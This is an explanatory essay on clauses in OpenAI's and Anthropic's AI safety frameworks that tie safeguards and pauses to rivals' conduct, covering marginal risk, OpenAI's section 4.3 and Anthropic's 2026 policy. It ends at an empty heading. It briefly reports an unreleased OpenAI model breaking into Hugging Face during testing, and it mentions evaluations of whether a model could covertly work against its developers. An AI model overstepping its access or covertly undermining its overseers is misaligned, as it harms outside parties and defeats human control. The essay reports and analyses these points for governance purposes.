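# Safety-framework clauses that depend on competitors, and whether laws on individual AI developers can restrain a race

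## What are competitor-conditional clauses and why do developers write them?

A competitor-conditional clause is a provision in an AI developer's safety framework that makes the developer's safeguards, or its promise to delay a model, depend on what rival developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that train some of the most capable AI models, have both written such clauses in response to the same problem. A developer that delays a model until it is safer bears all the disadvantages of the delay, and the delay does not reduce the danger from its rivals' models.

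Suppose developers A and B each find that their newest model can coach an amateur through making a pathogen, and that reliable safeguards would take six months to build. If A delays release and B does not, the amateur and A's paying customers can all use B's model instead. If neither waits, both keep their customers and the danger is greatest. The public would be safest if both waited, but neither developer can make the other wait.

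Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build protection while others trained and released models without it, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow development without some action by regulators.

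It is still unclear how much a developer loses by being cautious. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that safeguards take money and time, although no framework they examined openly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for relaxing them. They also note that a reputation for safety can win customers, partners and staff, which would offset part of the loss.

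### Frameworks, thresholds and if-then commitments

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen in October 2025, including the Shanghai AI Lab's.

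Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists several that work against malicious users: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use to stop people who get past the refusals, and giving access only to people the developer trusts. Security controls protect the model's weights, its trained parameters, because anyone who obtains them can undo the refusal training.

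A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers build their frameworks on promises of the form "if this capability, then this safeguard". Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains these if-then commitments with the example of a model that can advise a novice on chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky later led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy.

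In Karnofsky's example, the developer first names the ability that would trigger its promise, which is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer then tests its models for that ability. Testers cannot run the real experiment, so they use substitutes. They might give volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless organism. More often, they ask the model chemistry and biology questions and take a poor score as evidence that the ability is still some way off. Once a model has the ability, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither release nor keep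 the model. Karnofsky notes that this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a concrete version of the same promise. A model reaches the threshold OpenAI calls High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before any outside release. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.

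In this plain form, an if-then commitment does not depend on what rivals do, and its last step, the pause, is expensive. Promising to pause whatever rivals do has two other problems. First, some safeguards may be beyond the ability of any single company. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Second, an unconditional promise gives a developer a motive not to declare that its model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic saw this problem in its own earlier policy, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In their view, an escape clause does not remove the motive, because a developer that wants to use one gains by arguing that its own contribution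 to the danger is small, even when it is large.

### Absolute, baseline and marginal risk

That last argument depends on how the developer measures risk. Absolute risk is the risk a developer's model poses, without any discount for the risk that other models already pose. Baseline risk is the risk that exists regardless of what the developer does. Marginal risk is the risk that the developer's model adds to the baseline.

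Invented figures can illustrate the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Suppose a rival's unprotected model is already on the market and creates a 2 per cent chance each year of a serious attack. A developer has a similar model, which would also create a 2 per cent chance if it were the only one available. Releasing it without protection alongside the rival's model might raise the total to only 2.2 per cent, because most would-be attackers already have what they need. The developer's model then has an absolute risk of 2 per cent and a marginal risk of 0.2 percentage points. If the developer has promised to keep absolute risk below 1 per cent, it must build safeguards or wait, but if the same limit applies to marginal risk, it may release at once. The case for relaxing safeguards depends on the marginal risk really being small and on the developer being able to know that.

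A rival's model is only one of the baselines a developer can choose. Williams and colleagues also list human performance, the models available in some past year, and the developer's own previous model. Unlike a baseline tied to a past year, one tied to a rival's product can change whenever the rival releases something new. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses both. It defines the High threshold for biology relative to the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release cannot move that threshold. But under a separate section on marginal risk, such a release can change the safeguards OpenAI requires once a model has crossed it. Williams and colleagues regard the comparison with competitors as unusual among industries that manage serious hazards. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

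### Three kinds of clause

Developers have written three kinds of competitor-conditional clauses. The first lets a developer relax its safety commitments when rivals are lax, the second requires a delay only while the developer leads, and the third requires the developer to match safer rivals.

A permission to relax lets a developer that starts with a full set of safeguards lower them if a rival has a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. The main example is OpenAI's April 2025 clause, which comes with conditions, including that OpenAI publicly acknowledge any change. The permission never requires a developer to relax its safeguards, but a developer that does so can say it has kept to its framework.

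A lead-dependent delay has a different rationale. A company that is well ahead can use some of its lead for safety work without letting a less careful company overtake it, but a company in second place has no lead to use. Anthropic's 2026 policy is the main example. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that pauses no longer apply if the company believes it does not lead its competitors. Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under the two kinds of clause. OpenAI's permission takes effect only after rigorous confirmation of what the rival has done, so a developer in doubt keeps its safeguards in place. Under a lead-dependent clause, a developer unsure of its position can conclude that it owes no delay.

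The duty to match encourages stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, if good evidence shows that a rival's safeguards work better than its own, the company must try seriously to equal them, provided that doing so would cost it about the same or less. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its safeguards because others have done so or because it expects them to. However, the duty does not cover safeguards that would be much more expensive for Anthropic to copy, and the most demanding safeguards are the most likely to be expensive.

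### From OpenAI's Charter to the clauses of 2026

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an early promise that depends on a competitor's conduct. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

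The Charter promise would have made OpenAI change its behaviour in response to a careful rival, whereas the 2025 permission lets it do so in response to a careless one. The promise was still loose. OpenAI named no outside judge of whether another project shared its values or how close that project was to success, and it wrote in the same document that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough.

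In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later restated the promise as one to assist other organisations instead of racing with them. It is now unclear whether the promise still stands. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), who heads OpenAI, set out five principles for the company and left the promise out. He wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not say what would trigger this collaboration or promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's readiness to step aside, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the clause in it, on June 24, 2026.

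The first safety frameworks appeared in 2023, Anthropic's in September and OpenAI's in December. Under the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) would release only models whose risk scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. Williams and colleagues found nothing about competitors' models in that version. In Anthropic's first policy, they found one narrow exception, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

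Governments then gathered these company promises into a common text. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's commitments page.

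The Seoul text makes no exception for companies whose competitors are careless. But it is voluntary, and each signatory sets its own thresholds, which it may base on capabilities, estimates of risk or "other relevant risk factors". Signatories may also change their approach if they publicly explain the change. A company that defined its thresholds by marginal risk could therefore technically keep its promise and still release a model that looks harmless only when compared with a rival's.

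Within months, developers added broader conditions about rivals. Anthropic widened its emergency exception in October 2024. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its April 2025 revision, said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors' models in at least six of the thirteen frameworks. Anthropic's rewrite of February 24, 2026 went further by removing the implied promise to pause. The company's version history (2026) records three more revisions by the end of May.

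Karnofsky maintains that the rewrite was less of a break than it seemed. His post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A commenter on the post cited Karnofsky's 2024 primer, which warned that voluntary commitments and even regulation might be too hard to enforce on everyone, so that only responsible actors ended up following them.

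A developer-level law places duties on each developer separately, covering that developer's own models and conduct. The main examples are California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, which have begun to require safety frameworks that developers previously published by choice.

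## What does OpenAI's 2025 clause permit, and on what conditions?

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower the level of safeguards it requires of its own models if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to the ones OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.

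The clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards only in the capability area where a rival has been careless. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI's ability to speed up AI research). If a rival's model lacked safeguards against biological misuse, for example, the clause would not let OpenAI weaken its own safeguards against cyberattacks.

Even within that area, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to validate that they are.

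OpenAI says it included the clause because a rival's reckless model can raise the baseline risk and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. It added the requirement to stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". In the framework's change log, OpenAI also described the clause as a way to reinforce responsible practices across the industry.

One careless rival is enough to trigger the clause. OpenAI does not have to name that rival or list which of its own safeguards it has dropped, and section 4.3 does not require OpenAI to restore them if the rival later improves its safeguards.

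The announcement that OpenAI published alongside the framework describes a slightly different clause.

| | Framework, section 4.3 | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival does | Develops or releases a model | Releases a model |
| The rival's model | High or Critical capability in a tracked area | A "high-risk system" |
| What OpenAI must confirm | That the rival acted without comparable safeguards | That the risk landscape has actually changed |
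| OpenAI's remaining safeguards | More protective than the rival's | "More protective", with no comparison given |
| Sharing information | Promised | Not mentioned |

The word "develops" makes the framework's trigger broader than its rationale, because it covers a model that a rival trains but doesn't release. Outside attackers can't use such a model unless someone steals it. It could still do harm if the rival's staff misused it or lost control of it, but it would hardly make OpenAI's misuse filters less useful. In such a case, only the condition about overall risk could prevent an adjustment.

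### The other route, through section 4.2

A rival's model can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI doesn't invoke section 4.3. Before OpenAI deploys a model that has crossed a capability threshold, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under section 4.2, the group considers the model's capabilities, how severe harm could occur and how well the safeguards work. It also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, using any public evidence of those companies' safeguards.

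The conditions in section 4.3 do not apply to this assessment. The group does not have to rigorously confirm anything, and OpenAI does not have to announce that a rival's model influenced the result, stay more protective than the rival, or share information.

Suppose a new OpenAI model reaches the High threshold for biology, and its safeguards stop most, but not all, attempts to extract weapons advice. The group might ask for stronger safeguards if no other model offered such advice, but accept the existing ones if a poorly protected rival model were already on sale, reasoning that most attackers who got past them could have used the rival's model anyway. In the second case, OpenAI would have accepted weaker protection because of a rival, without formally adjusting its normal standard.

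A possible narrower reading is that section 4.3 governs every reduction in requirements made because of a rival, since it deals specifically with such reductions, and that the baseline in section 4.2 serves only as background evidence. OpenAI does not say which reading it intends. It promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, including any decisive context, which could show how much a rival's model counted. But it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

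Rivals' models do not affect which areas OpenAI tracks. One of its criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. A rival's release therefore cannot take biology off the list.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. It can also decide without the group's participation, so the framework says the group cannot "filibuster".

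The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and require reports. The process still included these bodies in late 2026, when OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the group may review its safety determinations and the committee may oversee them.

Section 4.3 does not specify who must confirm a rival's conduct, so these ordinary procedures presumably apply. The executive responsible for OpenAI's commercial success would therefore also decide whether a competitor's behaviour justifies weaker safeguards. The board can overrule that decision, but it relies largely on leadership for information. No outsider has to agree to the decision. OpenAI may ask other organisations to stress-test its safeguards, but only if it thinks a deployment warrants this and good testing is available.

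### What "meaningfully" and "more protective" measure

OpenAI puts no number on a "meaningful" increase in risk. It uses the same word to define its capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The first unprotected High model therefore adds meaningfully to the risk, and applying the clause requires judging how much a second one would add.

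In the earlier invented example, a second unprotected model raised the yearly chance of a serious attack from 2 per cent to 2.2 per cent. OpenAI could call that a small change of 0.2 percentage points. A critic could reply that the risk had risen by a tenth and that, if an attack would kill 5,000 people, expected deaths had risen by ten a year. Either description would fit the framework. OpenAI also does not say whether it would add up the effects of successive adjustments, each of which might look negligible alone.

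"More protective" is just as hard to define, because safeguards work in different ways. One company might train its model to refuse harmful requests very reliably but let anyone open an account. Another might have weaker refusals but check its customers' identities and monitor what they do. OpenAI suggests measures for individual safeguards, such as how quickly a company fixes a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals), but it doesn't say how to combine the results into a ranking. Each company could sincerely believe that its own safeguards were more protective and, if both had a clause like OpenAI's, each could cite the other as its reason to relax.

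The comparison also covers only safeguards, not the risk that remains after them. If OpenAI's model were much more capable than the rival's, it could have somewhat better safeguards and still be more dangerous.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, makes a related criticism of the ordinary standard for High models, calling it "super vague" and finding it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. If outsiders don't know exactly how strong the normal safeguards must be, they will find it hard to tell when OpenAI has gone below them.

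The condition is weakest when the rival has published an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its refusal training, and its developer cannot monitor how people use their copies. Almost any safeguard on a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers would be more protective than that. OpenAI could greatly weaken its safeguards and still meet this condition, so nearly all the restraint would have to come from the limit on overall risk.

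### How could OpenAI confirm a rival's safeguards?

Before using section 4.3, OpenAI would have to establish that the rival's model had High or Critical capability and that its safeguards were not comparable. Even the capability is hard to establish. OpenAI tests its own models for dangerous capabilities using versions that hardly ever refuse, because a determined attacker may find a way past the refusals. It has no such version of a rival's closed model. If that model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, OpenAI cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or was trained not to share it.

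The most obvious evidence is the rival's system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safeguards. A system card can describe monitoring and security measures that outsiders cannot observe, but the developer chooses what to leave out. Some models have no system card, but this is poor evidence that they lack safeguards, since developers do not always publish one promptly or at all. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article, Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted that when OpenAI updated its framework, it had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and that other companies had published reports months late or not at all.

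Outside tests can fill part of the gap. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a rival's product, and repeated success would show that its refusals are weak. The protection as a whole could still be strong, because the rival might detect a real attacker's attempts and close the account before the attacker got far. A tester with an ordinary account also can't find out how well the company guards its model weights.

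Evaluators with inside access can learn much more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models. Apollo will assess whether a model could covertly work against its developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Similar reports about a rival would be far better evidence than its system card. But these agreements cover OpenAI's own models, and much of the planned work concerns unintended model behavior rather than misuse by customers. A rival with poor safeguards also has a reason not to invite such scrutiny.

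The clause's wording covers both open-weight models and models that a rival has developed but not released. In practice, it is easiest to use against developers of open-weight models, because these models offer the clearest evidence. OpenAI could download one, remove the refusals, run its full set of capability tests and be certain that the developer had no control over copies already in circulation. The clause is hardest to use against secretive developers, because OpenAI could not test an unreleased model and would have to rely on the rival's own disclosures, a leak or a visible accident.

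Common standards would make the comparison easier. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards for AI developers. If rivals adopted such standards and let outsiders check their compliance, the meaning of "comparable safeguards" would not depend on OpenAI's judgement.

### The clause and the promise to halt at Critical

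Section 4.3 explicitly covers rivals' Critical models and does not exclude OpenAI's promise to halt development at that level from its scope. It is unclear whether OpenAI could keep developing its own Critical model if a rival trained one without adequate protection.

On a strict reading, section 4.3 does not let OpenAI override a halt in development, because it lets OpenAI change only the level of its safeguards. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. If section 4.3 allows OpenAI to lower that standard, it can finish specifying them sooner and resume development. The wording permits this reading, although OpenAI would still have to meet all the conditions. Goldman and Kahn described the policy more loosely, as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Their summary leaves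 out the conditions and the requirement that the rival's safeguards be worse.

In the framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the document before it had one. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an upcoming model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not meet its strengthened security requirements, rather than all development. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that the company had made Astra less likely to comply with harmful cyber requests and would monitor its activity. OpenAI cited these added safeguards, not any rival's behaviour,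 to justify going ahead. The first real test of the halt rule therefore did not involve section 4.3, and it took place before OpenAI had made the update it expected to make beforehand.

### Reactions to the clause

Goldman and Kahn reported that several AI safety and security experts praised OpenAI for publishing the revised framework voluntarily and for its clearer risk categories, while others saw the clause about rivals as a sign that the company's commitment to safety was weakening. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused AI companies of racing to build uncontrollable systems despite admitting the dangers. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, thought the clause showed that none of OpenAI's statements on safety was "carved in stone" and that competitive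 pressure drove its decisions.

The article presented these comments as responses to a single line in OpenAI's announcement, which states that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it did not quote the conditions that follow. The criticism therefore addresses the principle of relaxing safeguards because of a rival, not whether the conditions would prevent abuse. Marcus is right that OpenAI can change its commitments, since the company calls the framework a living document. Tegmark's charge is harder to assess from the text alone. If OpenAI keeps its promise to stay more protective than the rival, its safeguards cannot fall to the rival's level, but they can still fall a long way towards it.

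The best argument for the clause is that it requires OpenAI to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. OpenAI would have to admit that it had weakened its safeguards, and would in effect be accusing a competitor of recklessness. A company that cares about its reputation would not do that lightly. This requirement would be a stronger deterrent if OpenAI also had to name the rival and describe exactly how it had changed its own safeguards, because outsiders could then check the comparison.

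Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, told Goldman and Kahn that it was useful for companies to share their thinking on risk, but she worried that they might give risks a lower priority just as their models came close to posing them.

### Has OpenAI used the clause, and will it survive?

As of early December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have invoked section 4.3. Invoking it requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one suggests that OpenAI has not used the section, provided it has followed its own rules. Section 4.2 has no such requirement, so rivals' models may have influenced the Safety Advisory Group's assessments without any public announcement.

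In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework. It had concluded that the document, much of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to Astra's cyber abilities and to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also responded to the danger from its own models by making new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, although this required roughly 20 per cent more computing.

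The new framework does not appear to have been published by early December. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described "a framework to codify these practices" as work in progress, but did not make clear whether this was the rewritten Preparedness Framework or a separate document. OpenAI was still using the old capability levels. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on November 5 that the company had rated a specialised hacking model Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal compliance, had also committed the company to keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework alongside it. The April 2025 text, including section 4.3, therefore still seems to be in force.

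It is not yet known whether the rewrite will keep the clause. OpenAI's growing use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, does not indicate whether it will, because OpenAI could use one either to show that a model's absolute risk is low or to argue that the model adds little to the danger from a rival's. Deleting section 4.3 would not by itself make OpenAI's safeguards independent of its competitors. If section 4.2 stayed as it is, the company could still take rivals' models into account in every deployment decision, and no separate clause would require it to acknowledge an adjustment.

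## How does Anthropic tie its safeguards to its competitors?

Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay its most powerful models only when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all its close competitors are demonstrably careful. Its plans for the safeguards it already uses do not depend on competitors. It began in 2023 with nearly the opposite rule, that a competitor's dangerous model could not excuse one of its own. The whole policy is voluntary, and Anthropic covers its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents.

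### The 2023 exception and the 2024 footnote

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that under this scheme it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the system "implicitly requires" the pause.

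A footnote in that first version excluded other advanced AI systems from the baseline against which Anthropic measured its own models' risk. Anthropic accepted that a model might later need less protection, for example because defences against biological attack had improved or dangerous information had become easier to find, but it refused to count other companies' language models as a source of that information. The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. In the earlier invented example, this rule would have made Anthropic answer for its model's full 2 per cent risk.

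The emergency exception for a reckless actor on the verge of causing a catastrophe was much narrower than the later clauses. Anthropic's example was "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)", and a commercial rival with poor misuse filters would not have come close to meeting this description. Anthropic could imagine a "substantial loosening of these restrictions" if AI would help to stop such an actor, and it promised to consult governments and present its case publicly as far as possible. The exception was meant to let Anthropic build something useful for defence. Unlike Anthropic's later argument, it did not depend on the company's own contribution to the danger being small.

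In October 2024, Anthropic adopted that second argument in a footnote to version 2.0. It wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained the same words seven months later.

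This footnote reversed the one from 2023. Any frontier developer could now trigger the exception, even before finishing its dangerous model, and Anthropic no longer promised to consult governments first. In exchange, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI in its April 2025 clause, Anthropic did not promise to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously or to stay more protective than the rival. This reversal is not among the eleven notable changes described in the change log for version 2.0.

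Two features limited the footnote's effect. First, Anthropic attached it to the passage on changing the policy, so a reduction would presumably have followed the usual amendment process, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, proposed changes and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. Second, the main text still required Anthropic to pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and to wait until that security was in place. ASL-3 security was designed to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the weights.

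### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic gave three reasons for replacing this system. The first was that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had taken precautions anyway, but it found that it could not make a strong case for other companies and governments to act while it was uncertain about the risk itself.

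The second reason was that Anthropic had hoped governments would step in as the dangers became clearer, but found that they had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth. The third was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for future models by itself. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

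Anthropic's evidence for the third reason is weaker than it looks. RAND judged the security standard it calls SL5 to be out of reach for now, but in its new recommendations for the industry, Anthropic mostly asks for security roughly in line with SL4, a lower standard. The RAND report therefore does not show that the safeguards Anthropic now recommends are out of reach.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) splits its earlier single set of requirements into two lists. The first contains the company's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever other developers do. The second contains recommendations that would keep catastrophic risk low if the whole industry followed them, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

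Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendations for the industry when a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and expects that they will meet the industry-wide standard. Its plans and recommendations differ for a model that could help create new weapons worse than any past pandemic. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded, expert attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the weights. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

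The lists differ most on AI that can automate the work of top research teams. The recommended standard would require a developer to show that neither users backed by powerful states nor malicious insiders, including its own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans at this level include experimental security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review. None of these plans sets a level of safety to reach, and Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced.

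Not all of Anthropic's own plans are firm. Anthropic says it will keep measures at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections, but a footnote describes its list of plans as a summary of commitments made elsewhere. One of those commitments is that Anthropic will either follow its published descriptions of its practices or report that it has departed from them. Anthropic adds that it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of goals, is explicitly not a hard commitment. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching the experimental security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. These early steps are little evidence of whether it will meet the goals that conflict with commercial priorities.

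### The three commitments in Appendix A

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, lists three commitments that depend on competitors in Appendix A. They are the same three as in version 3.0.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Anthropic's promise | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes its lead is significant |
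| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Meet or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

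Both promises of delay depend on the term "highly capable", which refers to the automation of AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines "twice as fast" as making two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. For example, if developers had been multiplying their effective computing power by 9 each year, they would have to multiply it by about 81 in a year to meet this definition.

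Anthropic has narrowed the definition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared progress with what would have occurred without significant help from AI. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate so far. Suppose progress would have halved without AI because human researchers were running out of ideas, but AI tools kept it at its usual speed. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, which could have met the threshold under version 3.1 but would not under version 3.4. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace may give no reason to expect acceleration. Because the new threshold is reached later, the promises of delay also begin later.

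Anthropic also decides, partly by judgement, when a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a lower threshold in the policy it was about to replace, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

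#### When Anthropic leads

Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" about its competitors, but it can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy therefore requires more proof to start a delay than to end one. It does not define a significant lead in months or any other unit.

The delay also shrinks the lead that justifies it, so how long Anthropic must wait depends on the size of its lead rather than on how dangerous the model is. For example, Anthropic might be eight months ahead of its nearest competitor and need a year to build a convincing safety argument. If it regards a two-month lead as too small to be significant, it may resume after six months, with half of the work still to do. The commitment could still be valuable, because a well-placed leader could do a great deal of safety work in six months.

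#### When competitors are careful

The second promise of delay applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor that has a highly capable model or will soon have one. A single careless or secretive competitor is enough to cancel it. If three competitors published detailed safety arguments and let outsiders check them while a fourth disclosed almost nothing, Anthropic could not have strong evidence about all four, even if the fourth was careful.

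When the condition is met, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' overall protection, as far as it can judge that protection, and to stop developing and deploying highly capable models as needed until it does. The promise sets no limit on what Anthropic must give up to do this. Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety, meaning evidence that others can understand and check, so that careful companies do not relax their safeguards merely because they misjudge one another.

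#### When one competitor has a better safeguard

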